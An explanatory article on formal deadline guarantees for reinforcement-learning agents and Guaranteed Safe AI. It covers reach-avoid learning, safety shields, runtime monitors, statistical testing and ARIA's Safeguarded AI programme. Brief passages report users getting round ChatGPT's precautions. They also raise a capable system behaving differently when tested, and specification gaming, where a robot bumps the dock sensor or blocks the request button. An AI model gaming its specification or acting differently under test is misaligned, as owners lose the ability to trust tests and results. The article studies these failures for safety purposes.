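With a reward of 1 on arrival, the discounted value is the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the arrival time. The short corridor has the higher value for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because $\gamma^T$ is convex in $T$, its average for the short corridor is at least $\gamma^{6.4}$, which is more than $\gamma^9$. Adjusting the discount factor therefore can't fix the problem. Discounting gives more value to arriving at step 4 than at step 9, although both are on time, and it still gives some value to arriving late, at step 16.

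A reward that matches the deadline is 1 for arriving within 10 steps and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The average reward then equals the probability of arriving on time. The best choice depends on how many steps remain, as with the ramp and the long route, so the agent's state has to include that number. Otherwise the agent's value estimate for the junction averages over visits with different amounts of time left and may be wrong for all of them.

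*Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, distinguishes policies that arrive "as soon as possible" from those that are "deadline-safe". Its definitions assume an environment without chance, where the two goals cannot conflict because if any policy meets the deadline from every start, the fastest one does too. A deadline-safe policy need not be the fastest, since a robot one step from its goal with two steps left can wait once and still be on time. In the two-corridor example, the goals conflict only because the short corridor is unpredictable.

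Their concern is with rewards that favour speed when the task doesn't need it. A single reward at the deadline is neutral, but the agent may rarely reach the goal by accident and so have nothing to learn from. Rewards for getting closer solve that, but can favour faster policies. Liu and colleagues therefore pay rewards for progress and take them back after arrival, in instalments over the remaining steps. For a robot 3 steps from its goal with 5 steps left, the rewards could be

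- 1, 1, 10, −1, −1 if it goes straight there, or
- 0, 1, 1, 10, −2 if it waits once first.

Without discounting, rewards equal to the distance gained always add up to the starting distance for a run that ends at the goal, however long it takes. For example, a fast run and a slow run that both start at distance 10 each earn a total of 10. If the next reward depends on the time left, the past rewards and whether the agent has arrived, the state has to include all three, which may make it more complex than the problem needs.

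A second version of the reward gives every run that misses the deadline a total of −10. A policy that meets the deadline with probability $P$ then has value $20P - 10$, so if its value is within 1 of the best, its probability of being on time is within 5 percentage points of the best. A PAC guarantee on the policy's value is therefore also a PAC guarantee on its probability of meeting the deadline.

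Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others. One rewards a run for how well it satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for continuous quantities. The other rewards closeness to the goal and distance from obstacles. The tasks were to turn a motor to a set angle and a rotating body to a set orientation, each while avoiding an unsafe region. The table gives the percentage of safe, on-time runs.

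| Task | Deadline | Deadline reward | Temporal-logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 15 steps | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Motor | 20 steps | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| Motor | 30 steps | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Orientation | 15 steps | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Orientation | 20 steps | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Orientation | 30 steps | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The new reward helped most when the deadline was tight. But the paper's argument implies that a perfectly trained fast policy would also have met any deadline that was feasible from every start. The results are therefore evidence that the method trains better within a given budget, but they don't show that reaching the goal quickly conflicts with reaching it on time. The new agent's larger state may also account for some of the difference.

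### Reach-avoid Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, normally as a sum of rewards, and updates the estimates after every step. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a formula whose sign indicates whether the agent can reach its goal safely.

The formula needs two functions of the state. The first, $\ell(s)$, is at most zero in the goal and positive elsewhere, like a distance. The second, $g(s)$, is positive in unsafe states and at most zero elsewhere. At each step $t$ of a run, take the larger of $\ell(s_t)$ and the highest value of $g$ so far. The run's score is the smallest of these numbers, so it can be zero or less only if the run reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. The best achievable score satisfies

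$$V(s) = \max\left\{g(s),\; \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \min_a V(s')\right\}\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The inner minimum lets the agent count the present state or carry on to a better one. The outer maximum keeps an unsafe state from being cancelled out by later success.

This equation can have wrong solutions. For example, if the robot's motor is off in cell 3 of the corridor without wind, where $\ell = c - 0.5$ and $g = c - 5.5$ in cell $c$, the equation for that cell becomes $V = \max\{-2.5, \min\{2.5, V\}\}$. Every number from −2.5 to 2.5 solves it. A learner that starts with an estimate of −2 would keep that estimate and predict success, even though the robot can't move.

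Hsu and colleagues remove these solutions with a discount factor:

$$V(s) = \gamma \max\left\{g(s),\, \min\left\{\ell(s),\, \min_a V(s')\right\}\right\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s), g(s)\}.$$

This is as if the run ended at each step with probability $1-\gamma$ and the agent's score depended on where it was at that point. For the motionless robot, the only solution is now 2.5, which correctly predicts failure. In general, each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so there is exactly one solution. Q-learning on a finite grid of states and actions converges to this solution with probability 1, provided that exploration never stops and the learning rates shrink suitably. (The published convergence statement has a maximum over the next action where the update needs a minimum.) The convergence result holds in the limit and doesn't give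 the number of samples needed.

Discounting also makes the predictions conservative. For a robot that can step towards the goal, the discounted value in cell $c$ is $c - 0.5 - (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^c)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value predicts success only from cells 0 to 2, with 0.95 from cells 0 to 4, and with 0.99 from all the safe cells. Hsu and colleagues prove that the predicted set always lies inside the true set and, under mild conditions, approaches it as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

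The boundary of the predicted set depends on how $\ell$ and $g$ measure distance as well as on the discount factor, so the discount factor isn't a deadline. A deadline still requires the step counter, and running out of steps before reaching the goal must count as unsafe.

### Where the zero-violation claim comes from

For larger problems, Hsu and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network, so the convergence proof no longer applies. The network made dangerous errors, predicting success from states where its own policy failed. They report false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it.

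The remedy is to check the network's output in simulation before relying on it. Before the agent acts, a simulator applies the proposed action and then follows the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the reach-avoid policy takes over. For the cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, which is true by construction if the simulator is accurate. The zero-violation guarantee therefore depends on having a model available while the agent runs, and the samples only supply the policy to simulate.

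Like a safety shield, the check alone would let the corridor robot wait forever. But the simulation also shows how many steps the reach-avoid policy needs, so the supervisor could apply the earlier rule for a baseline policy with a known arrival time. If the simulator is accurate, the robot would then be certain to meet the deadline as well.

### Automaton-constrained Q-learning

Tasks often have several goals in sequence, with safety rules that change along the way. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi) translates such a task into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how much of the task is complete. The agent sees the automaton's state alongside its own. An automaton can also encode a deadline, because it can count steps.

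The method uses the automaton to extract a list of subgoals and a safety condition for each stage. The agent receives a reward only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, which rarely happens early in training. ACQL therefore also learns from failed runs by relabelling a place the agent reached as the subgoal. A second network estimates the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run, and the agent picks the most valuable action whose estimated margin is above a limit, normally zero.

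Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with reward machines, which attach rewards to an automaton's transitions, and with the Logical Options Framework, which combines separately learned skills. They report that ACQL outperformed existing methods on a range of simulated control tasks, including some where earlier methods failed to reach the goals or stay safe. They also ran it on a real six-jointed arm that had to reach goals inside a cluttered cabinet.

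This is evidence of good performance, but it does not guarantee how the trained agent will behave. Even a perfectly learned constraint would allow accidents in a random environment, because it applies only to the average, across runs, of the lowest margin in each run. If that margin is 1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.8, even though one run in ten is unsafe. The return is also discounted, so it favours speed, as with the short corridor.

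### Reach-avoid probability certificates

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* adapts the max-min update to chance. The aim is to spend as little as possible, on energy for example, while reaching the goal safely with at least a chosen probability. For a fixed policy, the update is

$$V(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min\left\{g(s),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\}\right\}.$$

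The letters have different meanings here than in Hsu and colleagues' version. The function $g$ is $-M$ in the goal and positive elsewhere, and $h$ is $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere, for some fixed $M > 0$. If the exact solution $V$ is negative at $s$, the policy reaches the goal safely from $s$ with probability at least $-V(s)/M$.

This bound gets weaker as the agent takes more steps to reach the goal. If a policy always reaches the goal in exactly $T$ steps, then $-V/M = \gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 37% for a policy that always takes 100 steps and 5% for one that always takes 300. The training algorithm, RAPCPO, corrects for this by dividing the bound by an estimate of the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. The paper notes that the corrected number is no longer a certified bound.

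The uncorrected number has a use that the paper doesn't mention. It can't exceed the average of $\gamma^T$ with failed runs counted as zero, and late arrivals contribute at most $\gamma^{k+1}$ each. Writing $v$ for $-V(s)/M$, it follows that

$$\Pr(\text{safe arrival within } k) \;\ge\; \frac{v - \gamma^{k+1}}{1 - \gamma^{k+1}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $v = 0.8$, this gives 77% for a deadline of 200 steps. But it requires the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

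The experiments covered three tasks without noise (PointGoal, FixedWing and Pendulum) and two simulated running robots, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, with 10% random noise in their actions. The baselines included three methods that constrain expected or worst-case costs, a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty, and RC-PPO, which is designed for deterministic reach-avoid tasks. With equal training, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78.5% of PointGoal runs, compared with 62.3% for RC-PPO, and in 88.7% of FixedWing runs, compared with 74.0%. On both running robots, it had lower costs and higher reach rates than every baseline.

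Much of the success came from giving the agent a signal before it first reached the goal. A simpler update, which is zero until then, brought Safety Hopper to the goal in 32% of runs, compared with 94% for the max-min version. When the researchers set the required probability to zero, Safety Hopper saved energy by barely moving. Settings between 0.1 and 0.7 produced high reach rates at moderate cost, while those of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain.

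### How many test runs a deadline needs

A PAC guarantee is made before training. After training, the owner can freeze the policy and test it without assuming anything about how the agent learned or how many states there are. Each test run shows by step $k$ whether the agent reached the goal in time, whereas no finite run can refute the claim that the agent eventually reaches it. Every simulated reach rate is therefore a rate for some deadline, even if that deadline is just the length of the episode.

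Suppose $n$ independent runs all arrive on time. If the true probability of being late were $q$, this would happen with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $q$ with 95% confidence, which is roughly $3/n$:

| Runs, all on time | Probability of being late is at most |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | one in a million |

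The same calculation can find a deadline instead of testing one. If the slowest of 299 runs took 52 steps, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of future runs will arrive within 52 steps. This guarantee holds for any distribution of arrival times, so a few very slow runs don't make it unreliable, as they would a calculation from the mean.

Late runs in a sample raise the upper limit on the estimated chance of missing the deadline. Liu and colleagues checked their PAC result on a simplified motor, using 50 random starts and a deadline of 100 steps. At its best, the policy met the deadline from 49 of the 50 starts, or 98%. They took this as confirmation because it is within 5 points of a perfect score. But with 49 successes in 50, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 90.9%. Even that bound is too generous, because 98% was the highest result from repeated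 tests during training, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. A fair estimate would need fresh runs of the chosen policy. Testing the "probably" in the PAC guarantee would also require repeating the whole training many times, since $\delta$ is the chance that training goes wrong.

Comparisons between algorithms need the same caution. A reach rate of 88.7% has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way if it comes from 100 runs, and about 0.6 if it comes from 10,000. More runs of one trained network reduce that margin but don't show whether a network from another training run would do as well.

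All these limits also assume that future runs resemble the tests. In the game between two cars, Hsu and colleagues took starting positions from which the attacker had won in simulation and tried 59,049 fixed sequences of moves for the defender, with a second round when the first was inconclusive. In 33% of the sampled positions, the search found moves that stopped the attacker from winning. The original simulations had used only the defender's learned policy, so running more of them would not have revealed the problem.

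## When the model, the goal or the clock is wrong

A proof that an agent reaches its goal within k steps holds for a model of the environment. The agent can still miss its deadline if the real dynamics differ from the model or if a step takes longer than its owner assumed. It can also meet the deadline without doing everything its owner wanted, if the formal goal leaves something out.

### How model error uses up the variant's decrease

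Suppose the variant $V$ falls by at least $\delta$ per step in the model, but the real next state differs from the predicted one, and this difference can add up to $e$ to $V$. The real decrease is then at least $\delta - e$, and the bound becomes

$$\left\lceil \frac{V(s_0)}{\delta - e} \right\rceil \qquad \text{for } e < \delta.$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $e = 0.4$, each step still lowers $V$ by 0.6, so the bound grows by a factor of $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. At $e = 1$ no bound remains, because the error may cancel all progress at every step. For an agent that starts with $V = 30$:

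| Error per step | Guaranteed decrease | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 38 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 150 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 300 steps |
| 1 | 0 | none |

An engineer can estimate $e$ from physical measurements. If the real position is within $d$ of the predicted one and $V$ changes by at most $L$ per metre, then $e$ is at most $Ld$. For example, if a robot covers half a metre per step and $V$ is the number of steps left, then $L$ is 2. A slip of 20 cm per step then gives $e = 0.4$.

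A certificate with a tiny decrease has almost no tolerance for error. For the docking spacecraft, the solver proved that $V$ decreases by only $10^{-7}$ per step, so with an error that adds $10^{-7}$ to $V$, the certificate no longer proves the deadline, even though the spacecraft may still dock in 50 steps.

Errors that don't recur raise the bound less. If all the errors in a run together add at most $E$ to $V$, the bound is $\lceil (V(s_0)+E)/\delta \rceil$, so a single error that adds 5 to $V$ moves the deadline from 30 steps to 35. Whether or not errors recur, the invariant must also contain every state within $d$ of a predicted next state. Otherwise, a small error could carry the agent to a state where $V$ doesn't fall.

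Sometimes the engineer knows only how often the model is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for this case. If a policy provably meets an $n$-step requirement in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the policy meets the requirement in the world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 96% over 40 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The guarantee weakens as the deadline gets later because the model has more chances to be wrong.

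### Shields for uncertain probabilities

An engineer usually has to estimate a random environment's transition probabilities from samples. Treating the estimates as exact is risky because a few lucky samples can make a dangerous action look safe. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. They assume that an opponent picks the worst values inside the intervals at every step.

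In the slippery corridor, suppose 90% of the sampled steps succeed, the others leave the robot in place, and the success probability is the same in every cell. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for that probability then gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal from cell 3 within 5 steps. This bound is lower than the chance calculated from the 90% estimate.

| Sampled steps | Lower end of the interval | Bound on arrival within 5 steps |
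|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.555 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.824 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.880 | 98.6% |
| Exact probability known | 0.9 | 99.1% |

The shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability with which the agent may still break the requirement. With a budget of 5%, the agent may take a route that fails at most 5% of the time, or toss a fair coin to choose between a perfectly safe route and one that fails at most 10% of the time. At each step, the shield divides the budget among the possible next states so that its worst-case average doesn't rise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the requirement, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under further conditions, the allowed policies include one that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy.

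The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields reached the required probability wherever they could be built, while shields based on point estimates often fell short at small and moderate sample sizes. With few samples, the robust shields earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for a robust shield to exist. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that passes all 15 could still fail up to 18% of the time, at 95% confidence, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

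The theorem covers safety formulas. Reaching the goal by a deadline can be written as one, so $\mathsf{F}_{\le k}\,\mathit{goal}$ qualifies if the shield also counts steps. The method needs a finite description of everything relevant to the requirement and a simulator that can try every action in every state. It also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for them, since samples alone can't rule out a rare transition. If the simulator is wrong, the intervals will be wrong too, however narrow they become.

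### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Intervals don't help much when part of the environment changes in an unknown way, for example when water spills in one room of a warehouse. Training a new certificate takes time and requires a model of the wet floor. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of the old guarantee still holds without retraining or a model of the change.

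Their method starts from a reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ with proved probability $p$, and in effect counts every visit to the changed region as a failure. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $V$ in that region. By the argument that bounds the chance of an accident, a run enters the region with probability at most $1/m$. If $m \ge 1$, the new guarantee is

$$p' = \min\left(p,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

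and if $m < 1$ nothing remains. In their example, a robot moves between two rooms with a proved probability of 88%. A change in a nearby room, where $V$ can be as low as about 3.3, reduces this to 70%. No better guarantee can come from the same certificate without knowledge of the change, since the robot might get stuck in the changed region and $V$ can't fall while it stands still.

Lutz and colleagues don't consider deadlines, but the time bound for supermartingales also applies here because $V$ still falls by $\varepsilon$ on average elsewhere. The full guarantee $p'$ holds for any deadline of at least $1/(\varepsilon(1-p'))$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the robot would have a 70% guarantee within 333 steps, compared with 88% within 833 steps before the change. The deadline is earlier because a 70% guarantee allows more runs to miss it.

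The experiments combined nine movements between rooms with changes in seven rooms. VeRecycle took about a thousandth of the computing time of a new certification and on average proved higher probabilities than certificates trained from scratch. Retraining from the old certificate proved even higher probabilities where that certificate had needlessly low values in rooms the robot had no reason to visit.

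VeRecycle is most useful when a journey has several routes. After a change in one room, the guarantee for the robot's original route across the warehouse fell to zero, but a route around that room still had a guarantee of at least 33%. VeRecycle's guarantee for the whole journey averaged 38%, compared with 20% for new certificates and 42% for retrained ones.

This assumes that the owner knows where the change is and that nothing changed elsewhere. Worn wheels affect how the robot moves in every room, including the one where it starts, so nothing can be reused.

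### Checking the certificate during the run

Another response is to check a certificate only in the states the system could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for safety certificates. At each observation, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the safe boundary inside the region. A failed check triggers a warning and can start a backup controller. The monitor requires only the limits on the controller's commands, not the controller itself.

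In the test case, one satellite approached another, with a control step every 0.1 seconds. Checking the whole state space took 50 seconds for the smallest certificate and more than two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, even with a 200-step lookahead. With a certificate that had already failed the full check, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs using a 40-step lookahead and in 181 using a 200-step lookahead. A short run can still be safe if it stays in states where the flawed certificate holds, so a warning doesn't necessarily mean that the satellite would have crashed.

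The approach still relies on a model to predict the region and a backup controller that can act in time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that runtime analyses mostly give guarantees over a bounded horizon and usually sacrifice precision or generality for speed. For a deadline, a similar monitor could check that a variant will keep falling over the next few steps. It would detect a stalled robot early, but the robot would still need some other way to reach the dock.

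### Steps and seconds

Henzinger and colleagues also assume in their proof that every check finishes before the next observation. An average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish this, because a single check could take longer than the 0.1 seconds between observations. They suggest running slow checks in parallel and looking further ahead to make up for the delay.

Most proofs count steps, but owners usually care about seconds, so the time bound is $k$ times the longest possible step. If a robot starts at $V = 40$ and $V falls by 1 with each half-second step, it should arrive within 20 seconds. If model error can cut that decrease by up to 0.4 per step and a busy processor stretches some steps to 0.7 seconds, the guarantee becomes 67 steps, or about 47 seconds.

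The clock matters even more when there is a backup controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies the simplex architecture to a rover that must visit a list of targets within a given time. The module that decides when to switch to the backup checks only one update ahead, so it can't detect a violation of "eventually", but the paper shows that the design can work with a deadline. If a mission may last 600 seconds and the backup needs 60 to finish it, the switch must happen by second 540. A clock that runs 10% slow reads 540 when 600 seconds have already passed, so the backup has no time left to finish the mission.

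### Reaching the wrong goal on time

A correct model and a good clock don't help if the formula describes the wrong thing. Suppose the owner wants the robot charged and writes the goal as "the contact sensor is on". A robot that bumps the edge of the dock at step 38 satisfies $\mathsf{F}_{\le 40}\,\mathit{contact}$, although no current flows. A robot can also satisfy the formula for answering requests by blocking the request button, so that it never has a request to answer.

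A tight deadline can make this worse. If lining up properly takes 45 steps and bumping the dock takes 38, a synthesis algorithm with a deadline of 60 might return either policy. With a deadline of 40, every policy it can return bumps the dock. If the goal had been a charged battery, the owner might have learned of the problem from an "unrealisable" verdict.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A simple proxy may match the intended outcome in ordinary cases, but a strong optimiser can find the cases where the two differ. They discuss learning specifications from human behaviour, but point out that even unlimited data usually fit many different reward functions. They also suggest using AI systems to find situations where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide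 which they meant. A verifier still cannot detect a misstated goal on its own, because it compares the policy only with the formula.

### When safety and the deadline conflict

Suppose the robot is three cells from the dock with three steps left, and a person steps into its path. If the robot waits, it misses the deadline, and if it drives on, it may hit the person. Either outcome violates the formula $\mathit{safe}\;\mathsf{U}_{\le k}\;\mathit{goal}$, which doesn't rank them. Worse, once the robot has missed the deadline, the formula is already violated, so a later collision doesn't count as a further violation.

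The owner therefore has to specify what takes priority. For automated driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by importance, plus a smaller set of core rules for a backup system. If safety comes first, the controller can solve the safety game, keep only the actions that the solution allows, and pick one that meets the deadline. If none does, it can aim for the earliest arrival it can still guarantee. In the example, the robot waits for the person to move and docks late.

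Some deadlines exist for safety, so "safety before deadlines" is too simple as a general rule. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so a backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup may need its own deadline, such as stopping off the road within 10 seconds. This deadline should rank above the passenger's arrival time and below avoiding a collision.

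If every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, a controller that minimises risk before anything else will never leave the dock. A workable alternative might be to keep the probability of an accident below some limit and, within that limit, maximise the probability of arriving on time.

Switching back and forth between controllers can also keep an agent from reaching its goal, as with the robot that alternated between two docks. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives two designs that rule out endless switching between a main controller and its backup.

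### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for general AI systems. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, so a specification can include reaching a goal by a deadline.

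Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A proof covers every case in the model, and outsiders can inspect and dispute its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect specifications and tools to be reusable, so each new system would take less work to verify.

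The obvious doubt is whether anyone can model an open-ended environment well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues state this objection themselves and give three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a suitable amount.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

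The first reply is right, but the weakened guarantee may be useless, as with the 37% over 1,000 steps. The second shows at most that an accurate model can exist, not that people could build or check one, and according to the paper, a model of human behaviour probably couldn't be both accurate and interpretable. The third is fair as a comparison with testing, though it doesn't make a proof possible in any particular case.

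Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by listing everything a person might do, without probabilities. This is a cautious choice for avoiding harm, but it can make a deadline impossible to prove. A person who may stand in a doorway for any length of time rules out every deadline, as does the door with no limit on its delay. The model would need a further assumption, such as that people move within 20 steps, which would be false for some people.

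The proposal also allows approval for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This shortens the time the world model has to cover. If a task has a deadline, the period has to last at least until then.

### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on these ideas. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out the original programme, which aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Its three technical areas were tools, machine learning and applications.

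By late November 2025 ARIA had dropped the machine-learning area. In an interview published as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team. The revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million intended for machine learning to the tools. It also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

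These reasons concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change isn't evidence that world models have failed. But it postpones the hardest modelling. A proof about a firewall or an operating-system kernel needs a model of software and hardware, and such a model can be far more precise than any model of a city or an economy. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, including systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. One of the programme's open questions is how fast the methods can expand beyond cybersecurity.

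### Language-model agents

Ammann's thesis mentions no proof that a language-model agent completes a task within a stated number of steps. Such a proof may exist elsewhere, but there are clear obstacles to producing one. The solver proofs for spacecraft covered networks with dozens of neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. A language-model agent's environment can also include websites, other programs and people, and nobody has a complete list of their possible next states.

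Stopping the agent after 100 actions doesn't fill the gap, for the same reason that switching off a robot doesn't dock it.

In a small, fully specified environment, the rule for a baseline policy with a known arrival time would guarantee a deadline. Suppose a language model agent has 100 actions to leave a database in a valid state, and a script can restore validity within 12 actions from any state the agent can create. A shield can let the agent take the first 88 actions and then run the script. The database will be valid by action 100 whatever the agent does, and the proof has to cover only the script, the shield and the database.
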